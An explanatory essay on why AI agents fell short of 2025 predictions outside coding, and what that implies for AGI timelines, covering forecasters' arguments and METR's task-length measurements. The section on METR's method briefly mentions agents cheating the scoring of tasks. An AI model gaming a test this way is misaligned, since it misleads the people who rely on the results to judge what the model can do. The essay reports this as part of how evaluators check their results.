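# What the 2025 gap between AI agent promises and results implies for AI timelines

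## What was promised for AI agents in 2025, and what arrived?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take a series of actions with tools toward a goal, with little human help between steps. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it produces text in reply to text. While a plain chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent might edit a file or fill in a web form, then use the result to choose its next step.

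Around the start of 2025, several leaders of AI companies predicted that agents would begin to do real work for people and firms within the year. By December, coding agents had many regular users, but agents for most other kinds of work had few. Forecasters have since argued about how much that gap should affect predictions of when AI will match human workers.

### How an agent works

Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, once crowdsourced 211 definitions of "agent". In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defined it as a large language model (LLM) that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

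An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives a user's goal and descriptions of the available tools, such as a search engine, a command line or a web browser. Its output can include a request to run one of these tools with particular inputs. Ordinary software around the model, which developers call the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the task is finished or the harness reaches a preset limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. The growing record of requests and results also serves as the agent's short-term memory.

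Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls and tools beforehand. The distinction matters for counting agents because many companies that claimed to offer them were selling workflows, according to The Decoder's *AI agents in 2025 will be all about managing inflated expectations* (2025).

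The Anthropic engineers also warn that errors can compound. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in June 2024 that models matched a user's request to the right function about 80% of the time, and that people would need 99% before they trusted an agent. If a task takes ten choices, each of which must be right, and the errors are independent, 80% accuracy gives about an 11% chance of finishing correctly and 99% gives about 90%.

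Real agents do somewhat better than this arithmetic suggests when they get a clear sign that something went wrong, since they can then try again. Coding agents get such signs constantly, because they can run automated tests after changing a line of code and use any error message to revise it. The Anthropic engineers gave this as a main reason why coding suited agents so well, though they still wanted a person to review the result.

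### The forecasts

Most later accounts quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In early January 2025 Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and see them "materially change the output of companies". He hedged this prediction with "We believe", "may" and "first". A few agents doing useful work at a few firms would satisfy the first half. The second half is much harder to satisfy, since a company's output can be measured. Just before this, Altman had written, with much less hedging and no date, that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" as it had traditionally understood the term.

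Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, was blunter. In a Davos interview on January 21, reported in Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), he began with "I think" and described 2025 as the year ChatGPT would move to "doing things in the real world for you". His modest examples were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. He then said, without hedging, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." By March 11 he had also dropped the "I think", calling 2025 "the year it goes from answering questions for you to doing things" in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025).

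Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry runs on, said at a trade show on January 6 that "the age of AI Agentics is here" (Seipel, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI agents are ‘a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity’*). He gave no date for the multi-trillion-dollar opportunity. He also called agents "the new digital workforce" (TelecomTV, 2025, *Nvidia CEO ushers in the ‘agentic AI’ era*). These remarks are too vague for a forecaster to score at the end of the year.

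Some people in the industry expected less. Logan Kilpatrick, who led Google's AI Studio product, wrote that agents "still need a little more work" before they could serve a billion users. In his experience, an AI ability takes about twelve months to go from technically possible to widely adopted, and The Decoder inferred from this that meaningful deployment of agents would come closer to 2026. Suleyman had said that consistent performance would need two more generations of models.

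Retellings of the predictions mostly dropped the hedges. City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* quotes Altman without his "We believe" and attributes to him a prediction he did not write, that agents would "completely upturn the workplace" before the end of the year. So part of what failed in 2025 was a stronger forecast than company leaders had made. This only partly excuses them, because OpenAI also missed its own internal numerical targets for agents.

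### What existed by December

Coding agents were the success of 2025. OpenAI had Codex and Anthropic had Claude Code, and OpenAI lists command-line, web and code-editor versions of Codex among its releases for developers that year. The Decoder reported Weil's view that using AI to write code made a programmer an early adopter at the start of 2025, while twelve months later not using it meant falling behind. Weil's company sells coding agents, so his account is weaker evidence than a usage count would be. Newport, a severe critic of the year's promises, calls these agents "impressively adept" at programming problems with many steps in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, but complains that no equivalent appeared for other types of work. Coding agents spread even faster from December 2025 onwards.

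The most prominent attempt at an equivalent was ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. It operated a web browser for the user and was meant for any kind of errand, from building a financial model to buying ingredients for a dinner party. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that about 4 million paying subscribers used it weekly at its peak, around the launch, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the project. That was about 11% of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT and used it weekly, but only about 0.6% of all 680 million weekly users. OpenAI had hoped for 10% of all weekly users. A few months later, the number had dropped below 1 million. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. The figures rest on a single source, but a missed internal goal is better evidence of disappointment than a missed public promise, because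 companies don't set internal goals to impress the public.

Customer support is the most likely exception to the pattern that agents worked only for coding. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that agents had let him cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells agents to other firms, so he had a reason to credit them for the cuts.

The most widely quoted figures for businesses as a whole come from the consultancy McKinsey, whose report *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations. Of these, 62% said their organisation was at least experimenting with agents. This included 39% who had begun experimenting and 23% who were scaling an agent, meaning expanding its use within at least one business function, such as marketing or human resources. No more than 10%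 reported scaling agents in any single function. Agents were most common in IT, where they handled service-desk requests, and in knowledge management, where they did research.

These numbers need some care:

- McKinsey ran the survey between June 25 and July 29, 2025. It is a picture of the middle of the year, and some respondents answered before ChatGPT Agent existed.
- The 10% ceiling is a share of all respondents. McKinsey put the question only to people whose organisations already used AI in the function concerned, and then recalculated the answers over the whole sample. If four in ten organisations used AI in some function, a 10% figure there would mean that a quarter of those users were scaling agents.
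- Respondents judged for themselves what counted as an agent, so some of the 62% were probably experimenting with workflows.

The first two points make agents look rarer than they were by December, and the third makes them look more common. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The survey is only an indirect test of Altman's harder condition, a material change in the output of companies. About 39% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, and most of those put the share below 5%. Singla and colleagues asked about AI of every kind, so the part due to agents must have been smaller, although City AM presented the 39% as a return on agents.

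McKinsey repeated its survey in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). The share of organisations scaling agents had risen from 27% to 40% among those with revenue above $1 billion, but had stayed at 22% among smaller ones. About two in ten respondents reported scaling coding agents across their organisation. The share reporting any effect on profit was essentially unchanged at 37%.

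### Three dates that forecasts run together

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular milestone. The forecast is best stated as a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by one year and 50% by a later one. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence differ enough to outweigh most arguments about evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the human authors checked, describes eight related definitions. Its own is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The review also shows how much wording matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the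 median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean economic growth speeding up tenfold, or AI automating a substantial fraction of cognitive work.

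Sarma and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about timelines comes from merging three different dates:

- Capability existence is the date when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- Operational deployment is the date when people have built that ability into widely used products and ways of working.
- The onset of societal transformation is the date when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable at a significant scale.

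Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The promises of 2025 differ in whether they concern capability, deployment or transformation. Weil's "be able to do that" is a claim about capability. Kilpatrick estimated twelve months between capability and deployment. Altman predicted deployment, with agents joining the workforce, and then something close to transformation.

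Nearly all the evidence of disappointment concerns deployment. User counts and surveys of firms measure use, and what they imply about capability depends on why use was low. One possible reason is deployment friction, which is anything that keeps a system from being used for a task it can do, such as required approvals, limited access to data, liability and habit. Friction produces a deployment lag, the time between an ability existing and its wide use. The other possible reason is capability shortfall, where the system cannot do the task well enough even if nothing hinders its use.

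ChatGPT Agent shows how hard it is to tell friction from shortfall from outside, since both can affect the same product at the same time. The source who gave The Information its figures attributed the low use to people not quite knowing what to do with a general-purpose browsing agent, which is mostly friction. Newport describes the same product spending fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website, which is a rather basic shortfall.

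How a disappointing year of agents affects the forecast dates for capability, deployment and transformation depends on what caused the disappointment. If friction explains most of it, deployment and transformation may come later than the optimists hoped, while the forecast for capability stays the same. If shortfall explains most of it, as sceptics of near-term transformative AI tend to conclude, all three dates have to move back. A forecaster who pushes AGI back by several years because few firms were scaling agents in July 2025 is assuming that shortfall is the main cause, whether or not they have argued for it.

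## Why do sceptics read slow adoption as evidence against near-term transformative AI?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the strongest case that adoption is slow because agents aren't capable enough. Many people at the time explained the low use of agents by saying that every new technology takes time to spread through the economy. Patel called this explanation "cope" and argued that people use it to avoid admitting that the models can't do most of the work.

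He is an unusual sceptic, because he expects AGI "in the next decade or two" and thinks people underrate how much it will change. He sets a high bar for it, suggesting AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. What he disputes is that such a system nearly exists and that firms are merely slow to use it. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that really matched a human worker would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee. It could read the firm's messages and files in minutes. The firm could copy a model it had already vetted, and so avoid the risk of a bad hire.
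2. Firms hire people all the time despite the trouble, and knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
3. AI laboratories earn a tiny fraction of that, "4 orders of magnitude" less by Patel's count (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).
4. Therefore the models are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is nearly true by definition. Patel borrows an example from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes: skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy quickly. An AI with all of their abilities could do the same, since finding out whom to ask and which forms to fill in is part of what a good employee does. Some obstacles would remain however able the AI was. Firms have contracts and a body of law for employing people, but much less of either for using a supplier's model that reads every file. A thousand copies of one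 vetted model would also share any fault that the vetting missed. These obstacles would slow adoption somewhat, but it is hard to believe that they could keep spending a thousand times lower.

The second premise is sound. Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide for work that can be done remotely. Labour receives about 60% of American output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, which gives about $7.4 trillion a year. He then scaled this up to the world, allowing for other countries having fewer such jobs. For wages of all kinds, Patel has used $50 trillion, and Fortune quotes about $60 trillion from Mechanize, a startup Erdil co-founded.

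The third premise overstates the gap, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than four. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had annualised revenue of $9–10 billion and OpenAI a little over $20 billion, or about $30 billion together. Erdil's $20 trillion is about 670 times that, and the world's total wages are 1,700 to 2,000 times that. A gap of four orders of magnitude would require a wage bill of $300 trillion, nearly three times world output. The premise still holds, since a factor of 670 is enormous, but the error matters to anyone who uses the gap to judge how far away AGI is, because a company whose revenue triples every year closes one order of magnitude in about two years.

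The weakest part of the argument is the inference that the revenue gap reflects missing ability, partly because low prices could also explain the gap. If several laboratories sold AI that could replace a worker, competition would push the price towards the cost of running it, and they would collect much less than the wages they replaced. Patel himself expects competition between the laboratories to stay fierce.

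The other reason is the supply of chips. Erdil put the combined power of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 at about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, and that of one human brain at about 10¹⁵, so the chips would match about four million brains. If each did work worth $50,000 a year, they would earn $200 billion, and three times as many chips a year later would earn $600 billion. The brain figure is a rough guess that could easily be off by a factor of ten. Still, on these numbers even a true AGI could not have earned trillions of dollars in 2025, and missing ability has to explain only about a twentyfold gap instead of a 670-fold one.

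Patel's experience with his own podcast is better evidence for his conclusion than the revenue figures. For years he has tried to build tools for it from language models, including one that picks the best clips from a transcript. That task takes text and returns text, so it should suit these models perfectly, and he has no legal department or procurement office to persuade. He says the models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" and he still hires people. One podcast is a tiny sample, but the models fall short there even without most of the usual obstacles to adoption.

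### A level is not a rate

Patel's claim that models in late 2025 fell far short of a knowledge worker could be true whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045. His argument is about how far the models had to go at one moment, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast they were improving. Anthropic's annualised revenue was roughly $100 million at the end of 2023, $1 billion a year later and nearly $10 billion a year after that, and Patel's argument would have led to the same conclusion at each of those dates.

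Revenue may not rise steadily as transformative AI gets closer. Patel notes that a small number of very good people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. A model that matches the median worker therefore earns less than one would expect, but its impact could be "quite explosive" once it matches the best. If so, revenue should stay low until shortly before transformative AI arrives.

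Patel gets his dates from a separate argument. Laboratories pay for practice environments that train models on particular tools, such as web browsers and Excel. This training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, so he infers that the laboratories don't expect that soon. He thinks human-level on-the-job learning may take another five to ten years. This is a claim about the rate of progress, so he could be right even if firms were adopting AI quickly.

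In the comments on Patel's essay, a reader defended *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research. The reader argued that if coding agents automate most of the engineering in AI research, they could shorten the remaining 5–15 years of work on learning to one to three years. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve the problem of learning.

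### Amodei's reply

In February 2026 Patel raised the diffusion argument with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei described two fast exponentials, one in what models can do and a later one in how far they spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

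Amodei's best evidence was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers can set it up very easily, yet large companies adopt such products many months later than individual developers and young startups do. In a large company, lawyers and the security team have to approve the product, executives have to justify the spending, and someone has to plan the introduction for perhaps 3,000 developers. Both groups get the same product, so differences in its ability can't easily explain the difference in adoption. Amodei's company sells Claude Code, and it may work less well on a large company's old code, but comparing large companies with smaller users is still much cleaner than comparing total revenue with total wages.

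Amodei also acts on this claim when he buys computing. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he has to decide early how much to buy. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He will not buy enough computing for that, because being wrong about the growth by a single year would bankrupt the company. Patel suggested that such caution fits longer timelines better. Amodei answered that he is fairly confident about the technology but much less confident about how soon the revenue will follow. He said it could take one or two years after powerful AI exists, and conceivably five.

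Amodei and Patel agree that current AI is not AGI. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," Amodei said, adding that everyone would know if we were. He also said that one of the things blocking deployment is a shortfall in the models themselves, which are unreliable at computer use (controlling a screen, mouse and keyboard). Patel accepted that diffusion would cause "a slight slowdown". They disagree about when more capable AI will arrive. Amodei's hunch, at about 50/50, is that AI able to do the job of Patel's video editor is one to three years away, and he is 90% confident of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten.

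*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that Patel retreated from "diffusion is cope" to the much weaker claim that "we are not yet at AGI", which Amodei never denied. It proposes testing the stronger claim by asking whether use of existing models would keep growing if nobody ever trained another frontier model. If use would grow for years, firms have left much of the models' existing ability unused. Patel had already addressed a similar scenario in a thread quoted in Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, where he denied that today's systems would transform the economy if progress stopped. He argued that large firms hold back because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their management is stodgy. Both views could be true, since use could grow severalfold after a pause without transforming the economy.

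The comparison with a new hire also leaves out most of the friction that real firms face. A full substitute for a worker would settle in by itself. A system that can do 70% of a job cannot, so somebody has to decide which tasks to hand over, check the output, redo the failures and rearrange other people's work around it. This friction exists only because the system can't do the whole job, so friction and limited capability are partly the same explanation for low adoption in 2025.

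Adoption also need not rise in step with ability. While checking an agent's work takes longer than doing the work yourself, hardly anyone uses the agent, and a modest improvement can then make it worthwhile for many people at once. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks this happened to coding agents in December 2025. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) explains that the chance of an error at each step fell low enough that delegating a well-specified task became faster than doing it yourself. As far as Wiblin could tell, the change came without any progress on continual learning, the lasting on-the-job learning that Patel considers the main bottleneck. So low use can persist until just before a product takes off, and on its own it is weak evidence of how close that point is.

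### Erdil and Besiroglu: a date from a trend

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on forecasts at the research group Epoch AI before they co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Patel is an investor in Mechanize. Their argument is about rates, while Patel's is about diffusion, and they published it in April 2025, before disappointment with that year's agents set in. In the interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil predicted that a drop-in replacement for remote workers, able to do literally everything they do, would arrive around 2045. Besiroglu told Patel to take about five years, or 20%, off that.

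Erdil starts from the same wage bill as Patel. He treats $20 trillion a year as the revenue that full automation of remote work would bring, and uses Nvidia's revenue to track the growth of the AI industry. At a constant growth rate, revenue would reach that level in seven to eight years. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year through the 1990s but has doubled at most twice more in real terms since 2000. Nvidia's revenue had also risen by about the same amount each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. He therefore assumes that the growth rate drops by about 30% with each doubling, which gives a median of about 20 years and a 30% chance of full automation within ten.

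Erdil grants that the date depends on the exact figure of 30%, but says that any slowdown would still give a forecast of several decades. This seems wrong. Reaching his threshold takes a little over seven doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take seven years at constant growth, about 26 years if the growth rate falls by 30% each time, and only about ten if it falls by 10%. A forecast of several decades therefore needs a sharp slowdown, and one example from the dot-com era is weak evidence for any particular figure.

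Besiroglu's version of the argument counts abilities instead of dollars. Over about ten years, AI developers increased the computing used to train the largest models by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and a major new ability arrived roughly once every three orders of magnitude: game playing, then language, then reasoning. He thinks three or four more are possible before the cost takes up a serious share of world output. At the old rate, that growth would add one ability. Doing remote work may require several that models lacked in 2025, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting with autonomy, and understanding images and sound as well as a person does. The count is a weak point because nobody has a principled way to say where one ability ends and the next begins. Patel objected that reasoning had looked just as hard and then took only a small fraction of total training computation.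 Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only because of the technology that developers had built over the previous five years or so.

Both men think outsiders underestimate how much a job involves. Erdil expected agents to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025 but thought this would matter little, because even travel agents spend most of their time on other things. This is a good reason not to treat success at such tasks as a step towards automating a job, and it makes failure at them weaker evidence about AGI than many critics of ChatGPT Agent supposed.

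Besiroglu said he would change his mind if an AI could finish a newly released video game without having seen any material about it, or if OpenAI earned something like $500 billion. Revenue of $100 billion would not change his view much, because he already gave it a 40% chance.

### Newport and Marcus: no date at all

Newport argues that a future in which AI dominates our lives would require something like working agents. Because these were still missing outside coding in 2025, he concludes that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" that company leaders had promised. He doesn't draw a timeline from this. For 2026, he advised people to stop reacting to predictions and respond to what AI can do now. He suggested answering "says who?" to the educator Sal Khan, who had warned of mass job losses partly because someone had told him that agents could replace 80% of his call-centre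 staff.

This is a fair correction to the promises of January 2025. But not knowing how to build something at the start of 2026 doesn't rule out knowing by 2028. His rule of waiting for visible effects also gives little warning if a technology becomes useful suddenly, as coding agents did.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, makes a much stronger claim. He told Newport that the technology underlying agents would never be able to deliver on the promises, and that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". If he is right, AGI requires a different technology, and steady gains in the current one are no guide to when it will come. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that he has also called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction". Low adoption in 2025 gives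 very little support to his claim about agents, because adoption would be low whether the technology can never deliver or just can't yet. The later success of coding agents counts somewhat against his claim, since developers built them from the same parts.

Newport also cites Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in October 2025 that this would be the "Decade of the Agent" rather than the year. Newport describes this as implicit agreement with Marcus. But Karpathy was predicting that agents will work, and Marcus denies that they will.

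### Who has changed their mind

Karpathy has changed his mind, at least about coding agents. According to Wiblin, he was calling agents slop in October 2025, and two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". This change concerns one kind of agent and does not amount to a new date for AGI. In May 2025, Erdil, Besiroglu and their colleague Matthew Barnett had written that engineers had to keep coding agents "on a very short leash" (*How to fully automate software engineering*). By the end of the year, many programmers were supervising these agents much less closely.

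It is less clear whether Erdil and Besiroglu have moved their dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares prominent researchers' forecasts over time, including theirs. The forecasts generally moved earlier between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu's did not. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, but FutureSearch's commentary does not name Erdil or Besiroglu among them. Newport and Marcus gave no dates to revise.

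Patel was still making the diffusion argument in February 2026. In his essay he had predicted that by 2030 the models would earn hundreds of billions of dollars without automating all knowledge work. In July 2026 Wiblin projected that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would pass $200 billion by the end of the year. If it does, the revenue part of Patel's prediction will come true about three years early. He had already said that such revenue would not persuade him that AGI had arrived, so it need not change his view of how capable the models are, but reaching it so early should make him less sure that AI is becoming useful as slowly as he described.

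## What do the gains in task length and coding show, and what do they leave out?

The time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI models are improving. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Models were improving quickly then, but they still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR found that the time a task takes people predicts very well whether a model will complete it. METR explains this by saying that agents struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step.

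### How METR gets a time horizon

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements:

1. It collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of these tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
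3. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and looks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring.
4. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and also the length at which it crosses 80%.
6. It plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives the time the horizon takes to double.

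METR fits the curve to the logarithm of task length. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where k sets how steeply success falls. In August 2025 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Those two values make k about 0.8, a gentle slope. On that curve, GPT-5 would fail 13% of 14-minute tasks and finish 13% of 23-hour ones.

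A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A long list of small jobs, such as a thousand one-hour maths problems, doesn't count as a long task.

### The readings

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. These are the results for the first GPT-4 and for some of the leading models of 2025:

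| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that March, which lowered the recent values somewhat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file as of October 2026, lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, down from the original 5.3. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

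The 80% horizons are much shorter. They were 20 minutes for o3, 25 for GPT-5 and about an hour for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's was four hours, on the chart that the writer Ramez Naam discusses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. When METR published GPT-5's result, a commenter replying to tdo called it strong evidence against the scenario *AI 2027*, which included a curve that reached four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. None did, but Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months later.

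METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those and estimated the other 26. Finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that the model fails, and the newest models fail few. Even for Opus 4.5, the confidence interval runs from under three hours to over twelve.

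*How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI has openly targeted in training its Codex models. The piece argues that the trend is a poor guide to anything else because METR measures exactly what the companies are working on, though it doesn't accuse anyone of training for the chart.

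### How fast does the horizon double?

The estimated doubling time for task length depends on where the trend line starts. METR's January figures are 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, equivalent to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold per year.

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set cut the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose just over fivefold in nine months, or one doubling every 3.7 months. Wiblin uses a doubling time of seven months until mid-2024 and four months since then, which seems a fair summary.

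*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), gives another reason to distrust the early part of the line. Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises with length for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models' horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably inflates the doubling rates that METR calculates from 2023 onwards. This effect doesn't account for the gains within 2025, because nearly all of those came above 30 minutes.

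In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon covers a narrow range of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores from about 40 benchmarks in many fields into a single number for each model. Wiblin would choose it if he could follow only one indicator. He reads it as showing steady progress from 2022 to 2024, then progress two to three times faster from September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) arrived. He also says that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

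Epoch estimates that the index has grown 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025 using its own version of the index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference is small enough that it may come from the different versions and periods.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent trend. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two measures aren't independent, since the rule is based on the models METR tested.

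Anthropic keeps its own variant of the index, and people disagree about what happened to it in 2026. Wiblin noticed in July that Mythos Preview had delivered roughly six months of progress in three months, after which the old pace seemed to return. He thought the most likely cause was that Mythos was a much bigger model, rumoured to be about five times the size of the previous generation. If so, the speedup was a single jump, and another would follow whenever a company trains a new largest model.

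By November METR had also studied Anthropic's unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the single-jump explanation fits only without the unreleased models. His reading looks better now than it did in July. But Naam points out that much of Anthropic's faster growth came from catching up with the leaders, and OpenAI's 16.4 points suggest a much smaller change elsewhere. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the argument about what caused the acceleration.

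### From five hours to a work month

Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 is a convenient starting point for an extrapolation. A work month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31 times as long. That takes almost exactly five doublings:

- At four months each, five doublings take 20 months, and the horizon reaches a work month in July 2027.
- At seven months each, they take 35 months, and it does so in October 2028.

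The uncertainty in the starting point matters less than one might expect. The four-month version gives 15 to 24 months if we start from the ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 instead.

The four-month line would put the horizon at about 43 hours in November 2026, and the seven-month line at about 17. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, has estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. That is closer to the four-month line, but Todd derived it from Anthropic's index, so it is another extrapolation and can't confirm that line.

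### What would a month-long horizon be worth?

An agent on that line would complete half of a set of month-long software tasks that were carefully specified and could be checked automatically. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

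The tasks are also in the field where models improve fastest. When a program can check answers, developers can train a model by reinforcement learning, letting it attempt many problems and strengthening whatever led to success. Code gives dense feedback of this kind. AI coding also has a large market, and AI companies want it for their own research. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

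Half the time is a low success rate for an employer. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, sometimes on another third, and never on the rest. Running the agent again helps only with the middle third, so somebody still has to find out which tasks it can't do and then do them. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

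The people METR timed were also new to the code, like a freelancer or an employee in the first week. Wiblin says someone who works with that code every day might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. The agent lacks the same context, so the comparison is fair as a test, but it is less useful to a firm deciding whether to replace experienced staff.

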